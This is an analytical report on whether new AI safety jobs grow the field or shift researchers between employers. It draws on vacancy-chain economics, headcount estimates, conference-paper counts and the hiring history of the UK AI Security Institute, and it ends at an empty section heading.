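# Do new AI safety jobs add researchers or move existing ones between employers?

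## What it means for a new job to add a researcher

AI safety work is paid research, engineering, evaluation or policy work aimed mainly at preventing serious harm from advanced AI. Governments, AI companies and nonprofits have created many such jobs since 2023. Some people say this hiring has enlarged the field by drawing in people who would otherwise be doing something else. Others say employers are mostly competing for the same few people, so each new team grows at the expense of an older one.

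According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), an overview of about three years of writing on hiring in the field, between 2,000 and 2,500 people will finish fellowships in 2026. These are funded training programmes, lasting weeks or months, in which newcomers do research under a mentor. Older people are also trying to enter the field. The interviews behind *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026) include professionals from law, government, technology and other fields, with 15 years of experience on average. But finishing a fellowship or applying for jobs doesn't guarantee a job, and the overview also describes a shortage of experienced researchers who could supervise the newcomers.

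That shortage is the main reason to take the bidding claim seriously. Fortune (2025) reported that engineers at OpenAI and DeepMind had become more likely to leave for Anthropic, and less likely to go the other way, while rivals tried to keep elite researchers with very high pay and strict noncompete clauses. This report is only background, since it covers AI engineers in general, and a company can poach engineers from its rivals while recruiting its safety staff elsewhere.

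The employers are mainly government institutes, frontier labs, nonprofits and universities, though some researchers work independently. Government institutes are state bodies that test or study advanced AI, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *Building AI Surge Capacity* (Institute for Law & AI, 2025) maps where such people work in the United States, but its category differs somewhat from AI safety work as defined above because it covers US citizens with the technical skill to respond to AI risks that threaten national security. In its map, CAISI had slightly over 20 staff in late 2025, while the frontier labs employed hundreds of researchers on safety and security. Nonprofits such as Redwood Research, FAR.AI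 and METR (which tests what AI models can do and whether they pose serious risks) are smaller than the labs and often pursue questions that companies neglect. University researchers are spread across many departments, and many are doctoral students and postdocs in temporary positions.

The answer matters to anyone who pays for a new post. Suppose a foundation funds a post at a new institute, and a researcher leaves a nonprofit to take it. If the nonprofit then hires someone from outside the field, the field has grown by one. If the nonprofit closes the old post, the field stays the same size, and the foundation has paid only for the difference between the researcher's new work and their old work, though that difference might be large.

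Economists who study local job creation have argued over the same problem for decades. In *Does "Trickle Down" Work?*, Persky, Felsenstein and Carlson (2004) describe two camps. Studies of a new factory's impact usually count all of its wages as a gain to the town. Critics reply that many of the workers would have found other jobs, so the gain is only the difference between the new wage and the lowest wage they would have accepted. Persky and his coauthors reject both extremes and try to trace what happens after each hire. In *What Are Jobs Worth?* (2004), they estimate about 50 cents of benefit for every dollar of wages in a newly created job. There's no reason to expect the same figure for AI safety, but the method applies well there too.

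### Added researchers and movers

An added researcher is someone who works in AI safety but would have worked outside the field if an employer had not created a job. This includes someone already in the field who would otherwise have left. A mover is someone who takes a new AI safety job but would have worked in the field anyway.

Both definitions depend on what would have happened without the job, which a CV doesn't record. A software engineer who leaves a bank for a government institute is a mover, even though she comes from outside the field, if she also had an offer from a safety nonprofit. She is also a mover if she had already decided to enter the field and would have kept applying until somebody hired her. Some people are this committed. At least three of the people interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* gave up stable, well-paid positions to attempt the switch, and most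 described spending hundreds of hours on applications, courses and similar activities. It is hard to know whether they would have got in eventually, because each post has so many applicants.

A hire that is counted as a transfer between safety employers can still add a researcher. Suppose a researcher at a safety nonprofit whose grant is running out plans to join a company's product team. If a new institute hires him first, he is counted as moving between two safety employers, but without the new job the field would have lost him. Someone who switches from product work to safety work inside a frontier lab may also be an added researcher, even though he doesn't change employer.

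A tally of previous employers can show where people came from, but not what share of them are additions. Whether someone is an addition can also change over time. A person who would have entered the field two years later anyway is an addition for two years and a mover after that.

Some people who take a new job have no old post to leave, such as a graduate choosing between two safety jobs. For them, the "old post" in the arithmetic below means the post they would otherwise have taken. If the graduate accepts the institute's offer, the nonprofit she turned down has a post to fill, just as if she had resigned from it.

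### The vacancy chain

When a researcher changes jobs, the effect on the size of the field depends on what happens to the post they left. The sociologist Harrison White set out a way to analyse this in *Chains of Opportunity* (1970), using clergy moving between parishes as one of his cases. He followed the vacancy instead of the person. When a minister leaves parish B for parish A, the vacancy moves from A to B, and then to wherever B finds its next minister. This series of moves is called a vacancy chain. Later researchers applied the idea to houses, football coaches, orchestra musicians and hermit crabs, which move into shells that other crabs abandon.

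Persky and colleagues give an invented example from Chicago. An instrument maker opens a plant and hires Mr Jones from a local firm. That firm replaces him with Ms Dee, who comes from a third firm in the city. The third firm hires Ms Black, who has just moved from Indianapolis, so no other Chicago firm has a job to fill and the chain ends. Two of the three hires, including the plant's own, were poached from other Chicago firms, but the city still has one more person in work. Any vacancy Ms Black left in Indianapolis doesn't change Chicago's total. For AI safety, the boundary is the field instead of the city, so a chain ends when someone from outside the field, such as a programmer from a web company, takes the open post.

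In their simplest model, a vacancy goes either to someone who already works locally or to someone who doesn't. They guess that the chance of a local hire is 0.6 to 0.7, which means a new job leads to about three hires on average. Because every vacancy is filled in this model, every chain of hires must end with someone from outside. Each new job therefore adds exactly one worker, however many times local firms hire from each other first.

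The dispute is largely about whether this holds for AI safety. A useful formula has to allow for posts that nobody fills and posts that employers close.

### How many researchers one job adds

Let p be the chance that an open post goes to an added researcher, and q the chance that it goes to a mover. The chance that it stays empty is then 1 − p − q. Let r be the chance that a mover's old employer reopens the post the mover left, and let A be the expected number of added researchers per new job.

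With chance p the job adds one person and the chain ends. With chance q × r the job goes to a mover and a second post opens. If that second post is like the first, it will also add A researchers on average. In all other cases the job adds nobody. Hence

A = p + qrA

and solving for A gives

A = p / (1 − qr).

Adding up the links in the chain gives the same result. The new post contributes p, the next post contributes p × qr, the one after that contributes p × (qr)², and so on.

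Three invented cases show how the formula behaves. The table follows 100 new jobs through all of their chains, with figures rounded.

| Case | p | q | r | A | Vacancies in all | Moves within the field | Posts nobody fills | Old posts closed | Added researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed hiring, most posts refilled | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.67 | 167 | 83 | 17 | 17 | 67 |
| Few newcomers, many posts lost | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 154 | 108 | 31 | 54 | 15 |
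| Heavy poaching, every post refilled | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 500 | 400 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

In each row the last three columns sum to 100, because a chain can end in only three ways: somebody new arrives, a post stays empty, or an employer closes the post that a mover has left. A is the share of chains that end with somebody new.

In the heavy-poaching row, the 100 new jobs add 100 researchers, even though four in five of the jobs go to people who would have been in the field anyway. Most of the added researchers work at other organisations, so someone who looked only at the new employers would mostly see researchers moving between employers. With mixed hiring, the new employers take on twice as many newcomers directly (40 instead of 20), but the field gains a third fewer researchers.

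So even with heavy poaching, a new job adds one researcher if employers refill every vacated post. A is then 1 whether newcomers take 20% of the vacancies or 80%. But losing even a small share of posts lowers A substantially. In the heavy-poaching case, A drops to 0.71 if employers close one vacated post in ten, and to 0.33 if they close half. If they reopen every post but one vacancy in ten goes unfilled, and movers would otherwise have filled it, A is 0.67. More moves lower A only when some posts are lost, because each move vacates another post that may be closed or go unfilled.

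Across the wider economy, r seems to be high. Schoefer and Mercan (2019), in *Jobs and Matches*, used an annual survey of thousands of German employers and found that 56% of job openings were replacements for people who had quit. In separate data on larger West German workplaces, one additional quit was associated with 0.74 to 1.0 additional hires, nearly all within the same year. Using American data, Elsby, Michaels and colleagues (2022) found in *Vacancy Chains* that workplaces often report exactly the same headcount for years at a time despite many quits, as you would expect if managers replaced everyone who left. But firms also shrink by leaving vacated jobs empty, as the Philadelphia Fed's summary of that research, *The Propagation of Vacancy Chains and Their Impact on Labor Market Dynamics*, notes.

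AI safety employers may not behave like German workplaces with 50 or more staff. Vacancy models assume bureaucratic organisations, where a narrowly defined position exists apart from whoever holds it, and *No Vacancies?* (2016) argues that many firms no longer manage their staff this way. If a small nonprofit has built a project around one researcher, there may be no post to advertise when that researcher leaves. In government, a rule can prevent a post from being refilled. A US federal hiring freeze was in force when the Institute for Law & AI published its map, though it had exemptions for national security and public safety roles. A nonprofit can also lose a research post without outsiders noticing. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* raises the possibility that when a nonprofit can't replace a departed leader, one of its researchers steps in out of duty. The organisation then has one fewer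 researcher.

*New talent is coming to AI safety* gives more direct evidence on posts that stay empty. Hiring managers interviewed for it described receiving hundreds of applications for single roles, 670 in one case, and one routinely found at least 20 people per round who seemed qualified to advance immediately. Yet posts stayed open for months, and some accounts described employers explicitly preferring an empty post to the risk of a wrong hire. Part of the explanation may be that applicants are weaker than their applications suggest. One organisation found that people with impressive operations backgrounds did surprisingly badly in work trials. The evidence comes from 25 interviews, and most of the 18 job seekers volunteered after reading an earlier article on the subject, so frustrated applicants are probably overrepresented. But if even a modest share of these posts never gets filled,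 the effect on A could easily outweigh that of poaching.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula has no clock in it. In the heavy-poaching case an average chain runs through five vacancies, one after another, and until the last of them closes the field has exactly as many people as before. The Institute for Law & AI found that even the faster US federal hiring routes routinely take three to six months. At that pace, five vacancies take 15 to 30 months. One senior candidate in *New talent is coming to AI safety* went through eight stages over eight months for a role managing a small team, and five hires like that would take more than three years. A funder who pays for a two-year post might therefore see the money run out before the newcomer arrives, even though A equals 1. (If most new jobs go directly to newcomers, this hardly matters.)

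A bigger omission is skill. The formula only counts people, and the person who enters at the end of a chain may be much less experienced than the person who moved at the start. Persky and colleagues also model a market with high-, medium- and low-skilled jobs, in which people only move sideways or up. In their made-up numbers, people from outside the local market fill 30% of high-skilled vacancies, 60% of medium-skilled ones and 80% of low-skilled ones. If we work this through for 100 new high-skilled jobs, the city gains 100 workers, but only 50 enter at the top level, with about 29 at the middle and 21 at the bottom. The contrast may well be sharper in AI safety, where juniors are plentiful and people who can set a research direction and supervise others are scarce. A foundation that pays for a senior post could therefore add one researcher to the field without increasing the number of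 senior researchers.

Counting new researchers can also understate a job's effect. A researcher who moves to a better-suited post may get more done there, and Persky and colleagues include these gains at every link in the chain when they value a new job. Some jobs also make further jobs possible. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* gives the example of a head of operations, whose arrival may let an organisation hire several more researchers. This effect is separate from the vacancy chain and can push the total above one newcomer per job, which the formula can't show because a chain that starts with one job ends with at most one newcomer.

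Finally, the formula treats vacancies as independent, with the same p, q and r at every step. White gave a chapter of *Chains of Opportunity* to interaction among vacancies. In practice the three chances change with the state of the market. Persky and colleagues cite an estimate for Germany in which moves along job chains make up half of all job mobility when labour is scarce and less than a tenth when it is plentiful. If ten employers want the same experienced researcher at the same time, nine will fail to hire them and may leave the post empty. The employers may also raise their offers, which could raise p, depending on the supply elasticity (the percentage rise in the number of people willing to do a job when its pay rises by one percent).

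Economists disagree about whether more hiring by some firms usually reduces or increases hiring by others. In most theories it reduces it, because recruiting gets more expensive when more firms compete for the same number of workers. The Philadelphia Fed's *Replacement Hiring Means Job Vacancies Beget More Vacancies* describes a model with the opposite result, in which firms replace the staff they lose, so hiring spreads until rising recruiting costs stop it. Schoefer and Mercan reviewed 15 empirical studies and found very little crowding out in the short run. I would be wary of applying this to senior safety researchers, though, because employers in ordinary labour markets can hire from a pool of unemployed people.

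Schoefer and Mercan quote a more basic objection that the economist Robert Hall raised to an early version of the theory. Hall argued that as long as the unemployment rate is steady, each person who moves from unemployment into work must be balanced by another who loses a job, so a chain never really ends and adds nobody. Schoefer and Mercan answer that chains can raise employment as long as other employers don't cut their own job creation by the same amount. In AI safety, whether other employers cut back depends largely on budgets. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, probably well over half of the field's philanthropic money comes from a single grantmaker, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). If a grant for a post at one nonprofit uses money that would have paid for a similar post at another, the total number of posts stays the same, and the grant adds nobody even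 if every employer refills every vacancy.

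## Counting the people who work on AI safety

If AI safety employers only hired from each other, the field would stay the same size. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) suggests that it has grown. In 2022 McAleese estimated that the field had about 400 full-time equivalents (FTEs), and the 2025 estimate is about 1,100. One FTE is a person working full time, or several part-timers who together work the same hours. Technical research, such as testing models or studying how they work internally, rose from about 300 FTEs to 600. Non-technical work (policy, governance and advocacy) rose from about 100 to 500.

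The 2022 figure roughly matches another estimate from the time. *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI* (Hilton, 2023) raised the figure used by the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours from 300 to 400 full-time equivalents. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but all these estimates are rough. The 90% confidence interval around the old figure of 300 ran from 100 to 1,500.

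### How the headcount works

McAleese searched the web for AI safety organisations, partly with an AI research tool, and visited their websites. McAleese estimated each organisation's FTE count from its team page, staff profiles and published work, and calls the result "an intuitive guess based on this information". For the frontier labs, McAleese also used research agendas and papers to estimate how many people had probably produced them.

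To measure growth, McAleese added up the FTEs at all active organisations for each year from 2010 to 2025 and fitted a curve to the totals. The best fit for technical FTEs was exponential growth of 21% a year. But a rise from 300 to 600 in three years is about 26% a year.

The two rates differ largely because McAleese didn't have past staff numbers and assumed that every organisation had always been its current size. Google DeepMind, for example, is counted as having 30 technical safety FTEs in every year from 2010, when the company started. The model's estimate for the whole field in 2015 is about 50 people, but a reader who was around at the time thought there were at most 30. Overstating past staff numbers makes growth look slower. If you add up the 2025 figures for every organisation that was active in 2022, you get 386 technical FTEs for 2022 instead of 300, and growth since then falls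 to 16% a year.

The same assumption can also make moves between employers look like growth. Suppose a safety team has 20 people in 2022, loses five of them to a new institute in 2023, and doesn't replace them. The field still has 20 people. But the model applies the team's current size of 15 to 2022 as well, so the total appears to jump from 15 to 20 when the institute opens. If the team had instead hired five people from outside the field, the model would show no growth, because it would apply the new size of 25 to every earlier year. So the 21% figure is weak evidence of whether new jobs add researchers. It's better to compare the two counts directly.

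### Where the extra people work

McAleese's 2022 list named 21 technical organisations with a total of 197 FTEs. It also had 80 people in an "other" category, including independent researchers, students and people on fellowships. McAleese rounded the total of 277 to 300. The 2025 list has 604 technical FTEs at active organisations. Matching the two lists row by row gives the following breakdown.

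| Where they work | Technical FTEs, 2022 | Technical FTEs, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations named in the 2022 list | 197 | 223 |
| Organisations founded later | 0 | 238 |
| Everyone else | 80 | 143 |
| Total | 277 | 604 |

(McAleese dates one Prague research group to 2023, but it was already in the 2022 list, so it is in the first row.)

Nearly three quarters of the increase is at organisations that didn't exist in 2022, such as the UK AI Security Institute (50 FTEs), METR (31) and the interpretability company Goodfire (29). This is what you'd expect if new employers had created most of the new jobs. In the most pessimistic version of the bidding claim, new employers take existing researchers and nobody replaces them. If all 238 people at the new organisations had come from the 277 counted in 2022, the older employers would have had about 39 left, but they have 366. So either the new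 organisations hired many people from outside that group, or the older ones refilled most of the posts they lost.

Headcounts at the older organisations changed very unevenly, though. Anthropic grew from 15 FTEs to 40, and Apart Research, which runs research hackathons, grew from 4 to 30. The other 19 organisations fell from 178 to 153 in total. Three closures account for slightly more than that fall. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and Sam Bowman's research group at New York University both closed in 2024, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave up technical research for advocacy the same year. Some posts therefore disappeared for good, as in the cases above where employers close the post a mover leaves. The counts can't show whether competition from newer employers contributed.

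The "everyone else" row is the hardest to interpret because it contains different kinds of people in each year. In 2025 it consists mostly of university groups and training programmes that already existed in 2022, such as the Stanford Center for AI Safety (20 FTEs) and David Bau's interpretability group (12). If their members were already doing safety work in 2022, that year's count was too low and some of the apparent growth comes from better coverage. But the 2025 list includes only two independent researchers. If there are still dozens, the 2025 count is too low and growth has been faster than it appears.

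### Errors in the count

Readers who worked at the listed organisations found many mistakes in McAleese's list. It gives 10 technical FTEs for the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre in Berkeley, but one of the centre's members estimated 18. The 2022 list had 25, so the centre appears to have lost 15 researchers in three years, when the real loss may have been closer to seven. Another reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, rather than the 30 listed. The first version also listed Apart Research twice, with 10 and 40 FTEs. McAleese replaced these with a single row of 30, and the corrected total for active technical organisations is 604 instead of 620.

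The Berkeley researcher's more basic complaint was that the list counts people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. Much of the relevant academic work happens elsewhere, and several Chinese groups were missing even though they use the label. McAleese agreed that the count is a proxy and that it leaves out, for example, a language model researcher who splits their time between ordinary benchmarks and new alignment methods. The Berkeley researcher expected these omissions to outweigh the overcounting of staff at safety organisations who do other work.

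For non-technical work, overcounting may be the bigger problem. McAleese counts 25 FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, which studies many ethical and social questions about AI. Someone who works there thought perhaps a quarter of this work, or about six people, was relevant to the risks of very advanced AI. The 2022 list included four people from the centre. The centre therefore adds 21 people to the field's apparent growth, but probably only about two of them reflect more work on those risks.

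Other broad institutes raise the 2025 figure in the same way. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which work on AI policy in general, have 15 FTEs each in the 2025 list. Neither was in the 2022 list, although McAleese says they were founded in 2018 and 2017. This is relabelling, because people enter the total when somebody starts to call their existing work AI safety. Relabelling clearly accounts for some of the fivefold rise in non-technical staff, so the technical figures are a better guide to growth.

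Even on the technical side, the choice of definition can change the total by hundreds. McAleese counts 105 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, including 20 who work on governance. In March 2026, the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) roughly estimated how many people at AI companies focus on safety. According to Mentat's summary, *Safety's rounding error*, the estimate was about 373 of the more than 11,000 employees at those three companies and xAI. About 200 of the 373 were at OpenAI, where McAleese counts 25. Six months of hiring can't plausibly explain a gap that large. More likely, Olson's figure includes jobs such as enforcing the rules on what users may do with a chatbot, but according to the summary, the column doesn't define a safety role. Using Olson's figure for the labs would add about 270 people to McAleese's total, nearly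 as many as the whole rise in technical FTEs between 2022 and 2025.

Nobody seems to have repeated the full headcount in 2026. Olson's estimate covers only four companies. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems* gives a worldwide figure of "only a few thousand people" working on the most important challenges from AI. That category is broader than McAleese's, and the figure is too vague to show a trend.

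The true number may be well above 1,100. McAleese has revised the figures for earlier years upwards. In 2022 he estimated that the field had fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, and in 2025 he put that figure at more than 100. One reader argued that if such revisions happen because it takes years to notice people who are already working, today's count may be too low by 50–100%. That is probably an overestimate, because part of the revision comes from a change of method. The 2022 model had each organisation growing steadily from its founding, while the 2025 model gives it full size from the start. But McAleese also attributed part of the revision to including more organisations, which suggests that the current list is missing people too.

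### Papers from outside the field's own organisations

Research papers can identify people whom a list of organisations leaves out. A dataset from 2026 covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the leading machine learning conferences. The dataset uses a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to sort the papers by title and abstract into four classes: AI safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. The model classed 2,328 papers as AI safety.

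| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

Between 2022 and 2025 the number of safety papers rose more than fifteenfold, while McAleese's technical headcount roughly doubled. If the people in that headcount had written all these papers, each would have had to become about seven times as productive. It's much more likely that most of the new authors aren't in the headcount.

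The compilers also searched the papers' full texts for names from a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders to see who was behind the work. They used a language model to classify each match as an author's affiliation, an acknowledgement or a passing mention. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a tie to a name on the list. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose text they could retrieve had one. The number of papers with a tie grew by 145 and the number without one by 800, so about 85% of the growth came from outside the organisations and funders that people usually think of as the field.

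Random classifier errors don't seem to be a serious problem. The model classed only nine papers, or 0.33%, as safety in 2019. Even if all nine were mistakes, the same error rate would produce about 40 false positives among the 999 papers classed as safety in 2026. Papers near the boundary between safety and other topics are more worrying. The compilers describe that boundary as fuzzy, and the largest safety topic in the dataset is interpretability (657 papers), which is close to the older field of explainable AI. A researcher who explained the decisions of image classifiers in 2019 and studies the inner workings of language models today may have moved from one class to the other without much change in their interests. Authors can also mention safety in an abstract because the subject has become popular, and the model uses only the title and abstract, which isn't enough to determine whether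 preventing serious harm is the main aim of the work.

The search for ties has the opposite weakness, since it misses organisations that aren't on the list and credits buried deep in an appendix. But if it had missed half of the ties in 2026, the true share would still be only 31%, against five in nine in 2019. (Nine papers are too few to say much about the 2019 share, of course.)

Conference papers also leave out much of specialist organisations' work, because a lot of safety research comes out as preprints, reports, workshop papers and blog posts. The dataset has only nine papers on AI control, Redwood Research's main subject, which is research on using AI systems safely even if they are working against their developers. So the 85% figure probably overstates how much of all safety research comes from outside.

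Still, many machine learning researchers have taken up safety topics without joining a safety organisation. Some may count as doing AI safety work in this report's sense, while others write one safety paper among many on other subjects. Most of them probably kept their existing university or company jobs, so they didn't enter the field through a new safety job.

### Job postings

On 1 October 2026, LinkedIn announced that AI safety roles had increased by 91% in a year. The announcement, a press release for a recruiting product, doesn't define an AI safety role or give the number of roles at the start of the year, so the increase could have been from 100 to 191 or from 10,000 to 19,100.

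The category may also be much wider than AI safety work as defined here. InternetUA's *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the announcement, describes the 91% as growth in vacancies. Its examples include a strategist for child and family safety policy at Google and a programme manager on a compliance team at Meta. If the vacancies counted in the 91% are similar, which isn't certain, much of the increase has little to do with preventing serious harm from advanced AI.

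Even with a perfect definition, a count of postings would measure how many people employers want to hire, which can rise without the field growing. A post that stays open for a year because nobody suitable applies adds to the count without adding anyone to the field. Poaching also adds postings, because it sets off vacancy chains. The previous section's invented cases had between about 2.5 and 10 vacancies per added researcher, so a 91% rise in postings could accompany very different amounts of growth.

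### What the totals establish

When someone moves between two AI safety employers, an accurate count of the field stays the same. The doubling of technical FTEs is therefore useful evidence of growth, even though the individual numbers are poor. If the technical field hadn't grown, the 2022 count would have to have missed about 300 people while the 2025 count missed nobody, and everything readers found in the technical list suggests that the 2025 count misses many people too. The 2022 estimate ranged from 99 to 558 technical FTEs. McAleese got the upper figure by taking the highest plausible number for every organisation, and the 2025 total is still higher. So it's fairly safe to say that the technical field has grown since 2022, probably by a few hundred people. Non-technical work has probably grown too, but a fivefold rise is hard to believe when the later list includes so many broad institutes.

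Relabelling is the main way a total can rise without anyone changing what they do. If a company renames its content moderation team a safety team, a headcount rises even though the field has gained nobody. The headcount also rises when an engineer switches from product work to a new safety post there, but that engineer may be an added researcher.

The totals are much weaker evidence about what caused the growth. A count of paid staff nearly always rises when employers create and fill jobs, and it doesn't measure what those people would have done otherwise. The AI industry was also expanding over the same period, and safety teams might have grown by 26% a year simply because they are part of it. One reader of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that the workforce that makes AI more capable grew by 30–40% a year, which is faster than either estimate for technical safety staff.

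The conference papers give another reason to doubt that the new jobs caused all the growth in the number of people working on safety. Interest in safety rose sharply among researchers whom no safety organisation employed or funded, and the same interest would have made people more willing to apply for safety jobs. If so, some of those who took the new posts would have begun working on safety anyway, perhaps at a university. But someone outside academia who wants to work on safety full time usually needs an employer or a grant. Distinguishing these cases requires looking at the people employers hired and what else they could have done.

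## Whom government institutes hired, and whom they lost

The UK institute is the easiest employer to trace, because it grew from almost nothing and its chair, Ian Hogarth, published progress reports. It began as the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023). According to the Taskforce's first report, the department that housed it had about 1,500 civil servants but only one frontier AI researcher when Hogarth arrived in June 2023. The government renamed the Taskforce the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025.

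### How AISI grew

Hogarth's first two reports measured the research team by its combined years of experience in frontier AI and gave no headcount. The total had reached 150 years by the second report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024) gave the first headcount, and the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) updated it three months later. The latest figure comes from *Director AISI*, a job advert the institute published in mid-2026.

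| Date | Technical staff | Combined years of frontier AI experience |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | 3 |
| September 2023 | not given | over 50 |
| October 2023 | not given | 150 |
| February 2024 | 23 | 168 |
| May 2024 | over 30 | not given |
| Mid-2026 | over 100 | not given |

After subtracting leavers, AISI gained two or three technical people a month for three years. At that pace it would have had about 50 by the end of 2024, the low end of Hogarth's target of 50–60. McAleese, whose headcount is described in the previous section, also estimated 50 technical FTEs at AISI, but for 2025. That estimate was probably too low, or used a narrower definition of technical work, since AISI reported more than 100 about a year later.

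According to the advert, AISI has about 200 staff, including people in policy, operations, delivery and national security. So up to half of the jobs are outside the technical teams. The policy jobs among these count as AI safety work as defined here, but jobs such as running the office don't.

Hogarth called the years of experience "our core KPI", which gives a manager trying to raise that number a reason to hire people already in AI. Hiring a DeepMind researcher with eight years of experience would raise it by eight, while hiring a biologist with 15 years in biosecurity wouldn't raise it at all. If the 168 years and the 23 researchers in February 2024 refer to the same people, they averaged about seven years each, so they weren't mostly new graduates. But the total measured frontier AI experience rather than safety experience, so an engineer who had spent seven years making models more capable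 would have added all seven and could still have been an addition to safety research.

### The people AISI named

The first three progress reports name ten people who joined the team or worked on it while on loan. The table shows where they came from and what is known about their later moves.

| Person | Previous work | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Nitarshan Rajkumar | PhD student | Left the civil service in August 2024 |
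| Yarin Gal | Machine learning professor at Oxford, kept that post | No longer research director by late 2026 |
| David Krueger | Machine learning professor at Cambridge | Back in academia by February 2024 |
| Oliver Ilott | Civil servant in Downing Street | Promoted within the department in 2025 |
| Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang | Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit | On secondment, so temporary from the start |
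| Jade Leung | OpenAI, governance | Gave up her full-time posts in September 2026 |
| Rumman Chowdhury | Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit | Left the research director role by February 2024 |
| Geoffrey Irving | Google DeepMind, head of a safety team | No longer chief scientist by late 2026 |
| Chris Summerfield | Neuroscience professor at Oxford | Contributed to an AISI report in December 2025 |

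That makes four from universities, three from nonprofits, two from frontier labs and one from the civil service. Irving and Leung are clearly movers, since they were doing safety or governance work at a lab and would presumably have continued. So is Krueger, who already ran a research group that worked on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend). Gal is harder to classify because he stayed an associate professor at Oxford. His appointment left no post to fill there, so it started no vacancy chain, and the field gained at most the extra time he spent on safety.

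Summerfield is more plausibly an added researcher. According to Hogarth, he had long thought about these problems and worked with DeepMind in its early days, but his main job was studying the brain. Ilott had run the Cabinet Office's COVID strategy team and worked on Brexit. Without the Taskforce, he would almost certainly have been running another part of government.

These ten are a small and unusual sample. Excluding Ilott, the two people on loan and the two who were already leaving, five remain, equal to about a fifth of the 23 technical researchers in February 2024. All ten would make up less than a tenth of the technical staff in 2026, and most of them have left. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) credits more than 40 contributors, most of whom the progress reports never mentioned, but it doesn't list their previous employers.

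The sample also overstates how much AISI relied on established specialists, because Hogarth was using the names to attract other recruits. He recalled a potential recruit telling him in July 2023 that he might get some good people but probably never "someone like Geoffrey Irving". Hiring Irving was therefore more newsworthy than hiring a good programmer from a bank would have been, even though the programmer is more likely to be new to the field. None of the ten came from cybersecurity or biology, although AISI's first tests of dangerous capabilities covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. At first the Taskforce got some of this expertise through partners, such as the security consultancy Trail of Bits, so those specialists kept their existing jobs.

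Poaching went beyond the leaders, though. In September 2023 the unnamed members of the Frontier AI Taskforce's team included people who had worked at three safety organisations (the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety), as well as at Microsoft and DeepMind. Hogarth also thanked AI researchers who had been telling people they knew to join. Hiring through researchers' contacts is likely to reach people who are already in the field or close to it. In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving wrote that people often asked about his move because they were considering something similar.

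### Who left, and who replaced them

In February 2024 Hogarth invited researchers to apply if they would love to work with Summerfield, Irving, Leung and Gal. By the end of September 2026, three of the four had left or given up their full-time posts.

Most people who left AISI early stayed in related work. Krueger returned to academic work and advocacy on AI safety after six months. Chowdhury left partly to concentrate on other projects in the field, and Hogarth said they would find other ways to collaborate. Neither departure reduced the number of researchers in the field. Rajkumar, the department's original AI researcher, announced his departure in August 2024 (UKTN, *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service*, 2024). By then AISI had more than 30 technical researchers, so replacing one was a much smaller problem than it would have been a year earlier.

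The government has replaced AISI's administrative leaders fairly easily, mainly with people it already knew. When the department promoted Ilott in 2025, it brought in Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, as interim director. According to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*, Beaumont had worked in government since 2007. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported that Henry de Zoete became director and Nate Burnikell chief strategy officer in August 2026. De Zoete is a start-up founder who had advised the government on AI and helped set up the institute. Burnikell had contributed to AISI's 2025 trends report.

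Replacing the scientific leaders looks harder. The AI Security Institute's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, lists Irving as a former chief scientist and Gal as a former research director. In mid-2026 the institute advertised for a chief research officer to lead it jointly with the director. Four months later, in October, its job board was still inviting expressions of interest in a research director post.

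Jade Leung remains in AI safety but no longer works full time for AISI. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that she would step back as AISI's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's AI adviser because of personal circumstances. She became its vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution. The government promised to appoint a new adviser to the Prime Minister but didn't mention a successor as chief technology officer.

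None of these departures is a documented move to a frontier lab. Matt Clifford, once vice-chair of the Taskforce's advisory board and later an AI adviser to the Prime Minister, did accept a global lobbying role at Anthropic in 2026, while planning to stay on as chair of ARIA, a public research funder. A committee chair criticised this as a clear conflict of interest in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). But Clifford was an adviser rather than a researcher, so his move is little evidence of whether labs are hiring away AISI's technical staff. Ordinary researchers can leave without any announcement, and changes in AISI's headcount show only arrivals minus departures.

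### Rules that decide who can apply

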